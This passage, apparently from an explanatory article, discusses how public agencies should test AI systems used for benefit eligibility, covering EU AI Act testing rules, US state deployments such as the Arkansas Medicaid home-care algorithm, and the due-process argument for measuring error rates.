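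The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, developers must test a system before it enters service, using measures and thresholds they defined in advance. Systems already in use get a further grace period as long as their design doesn't change.

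Developers may also test high-risk systems in real-world conditions at any time before launch, alone or with the agencies that will use them. The postponement covers only the high-risk duties, so the provisions on real-world testing appear to have applied since August 2026. A test can last up to six months and be extended once for up to another six. Its results must be reversible, which is an easy condition for a shadow trial to meet.

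The act generally requires informed consent from people who take part in real-world testing, and its definition of such testing seems broad enough to include a shadow trial on live claims. If so, the agency would learn about errors only among people who agreed to join, who may be less wary of the state or better at reading forms. The agency could check for such differences by comparing their claims with anonymous totals for everyone else.

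Developers must register a real-world test, but the entry is public only if the developer agrees. The 2026 amendments make it easier to look for bias, because agencies may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct discrimination. They must delete the data afterwards. A European agency could therefore check whether errors fall unequally on different groups, which Britain's DWP lacked the data to do.

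### What American states are doing

States are adding AI faster than they are publishing evidence about it. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that Florida's 2027 budget includes an AI system for checking food-stamp eligibility, and that other states are introducing chatbots to answer Medicaid recipients' eligibility questions. New Hampshire's unemployment assistant uses Google's Gemini. Advocates told Axios there is little evidence of safeguards.

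Arkansas is an example of what can happen without a test. The state used an algorithm to set disabled Medicaid recipients' hours of home care, and thousands of people lost hours. Kevin De Liban, who sued the state and won, says that it had not projected the cuts, and that for over a year and a half nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked. The state could have run the algorithm on current recipients' assessments and compared the results with their existing hours. That would have revealed the size of the cuts before anyone lost care, but not which cuts were justified.

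Amanda Renteria, who heads the nonprofit Code for America, recommends trying a system in small counties first and watching for sharp drops in eligibility. This is sensible, but it could mislead a state without comparison counties in 2027, when Medicaid and food stamps will have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks. Approvals may then fall even where no AI is in use. For example, if the approval rate falls from 80 to 70 percent in a pilot county and from 80 to 72 percent in similar counties without the system, most of the drop comes from the new rules. A steady approval rate can also hide errors if wrongful approvals offset wrongful denials.

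States may also be unsure what the law allows. Ho and colleagues point to federal rules that direct states both to have civil servants make benefit decisions and to outsource technology. They also describe one state agency's claim that its AI had "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog in a month, but clearing a backlog quickly does not show that the decisions were right.

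Ho and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to test such systems, because adopting AI without evaluation probably violates due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, courts judge whether a procedure is fair by weighing the person's interest, the government's interest, and the risk of a wrongful loss, including how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk. An agency that has never measured its system's errors can't say what the risk is. If courts accepted this argument, claimants could demand error rates, which no current federal rule requires states to publish.
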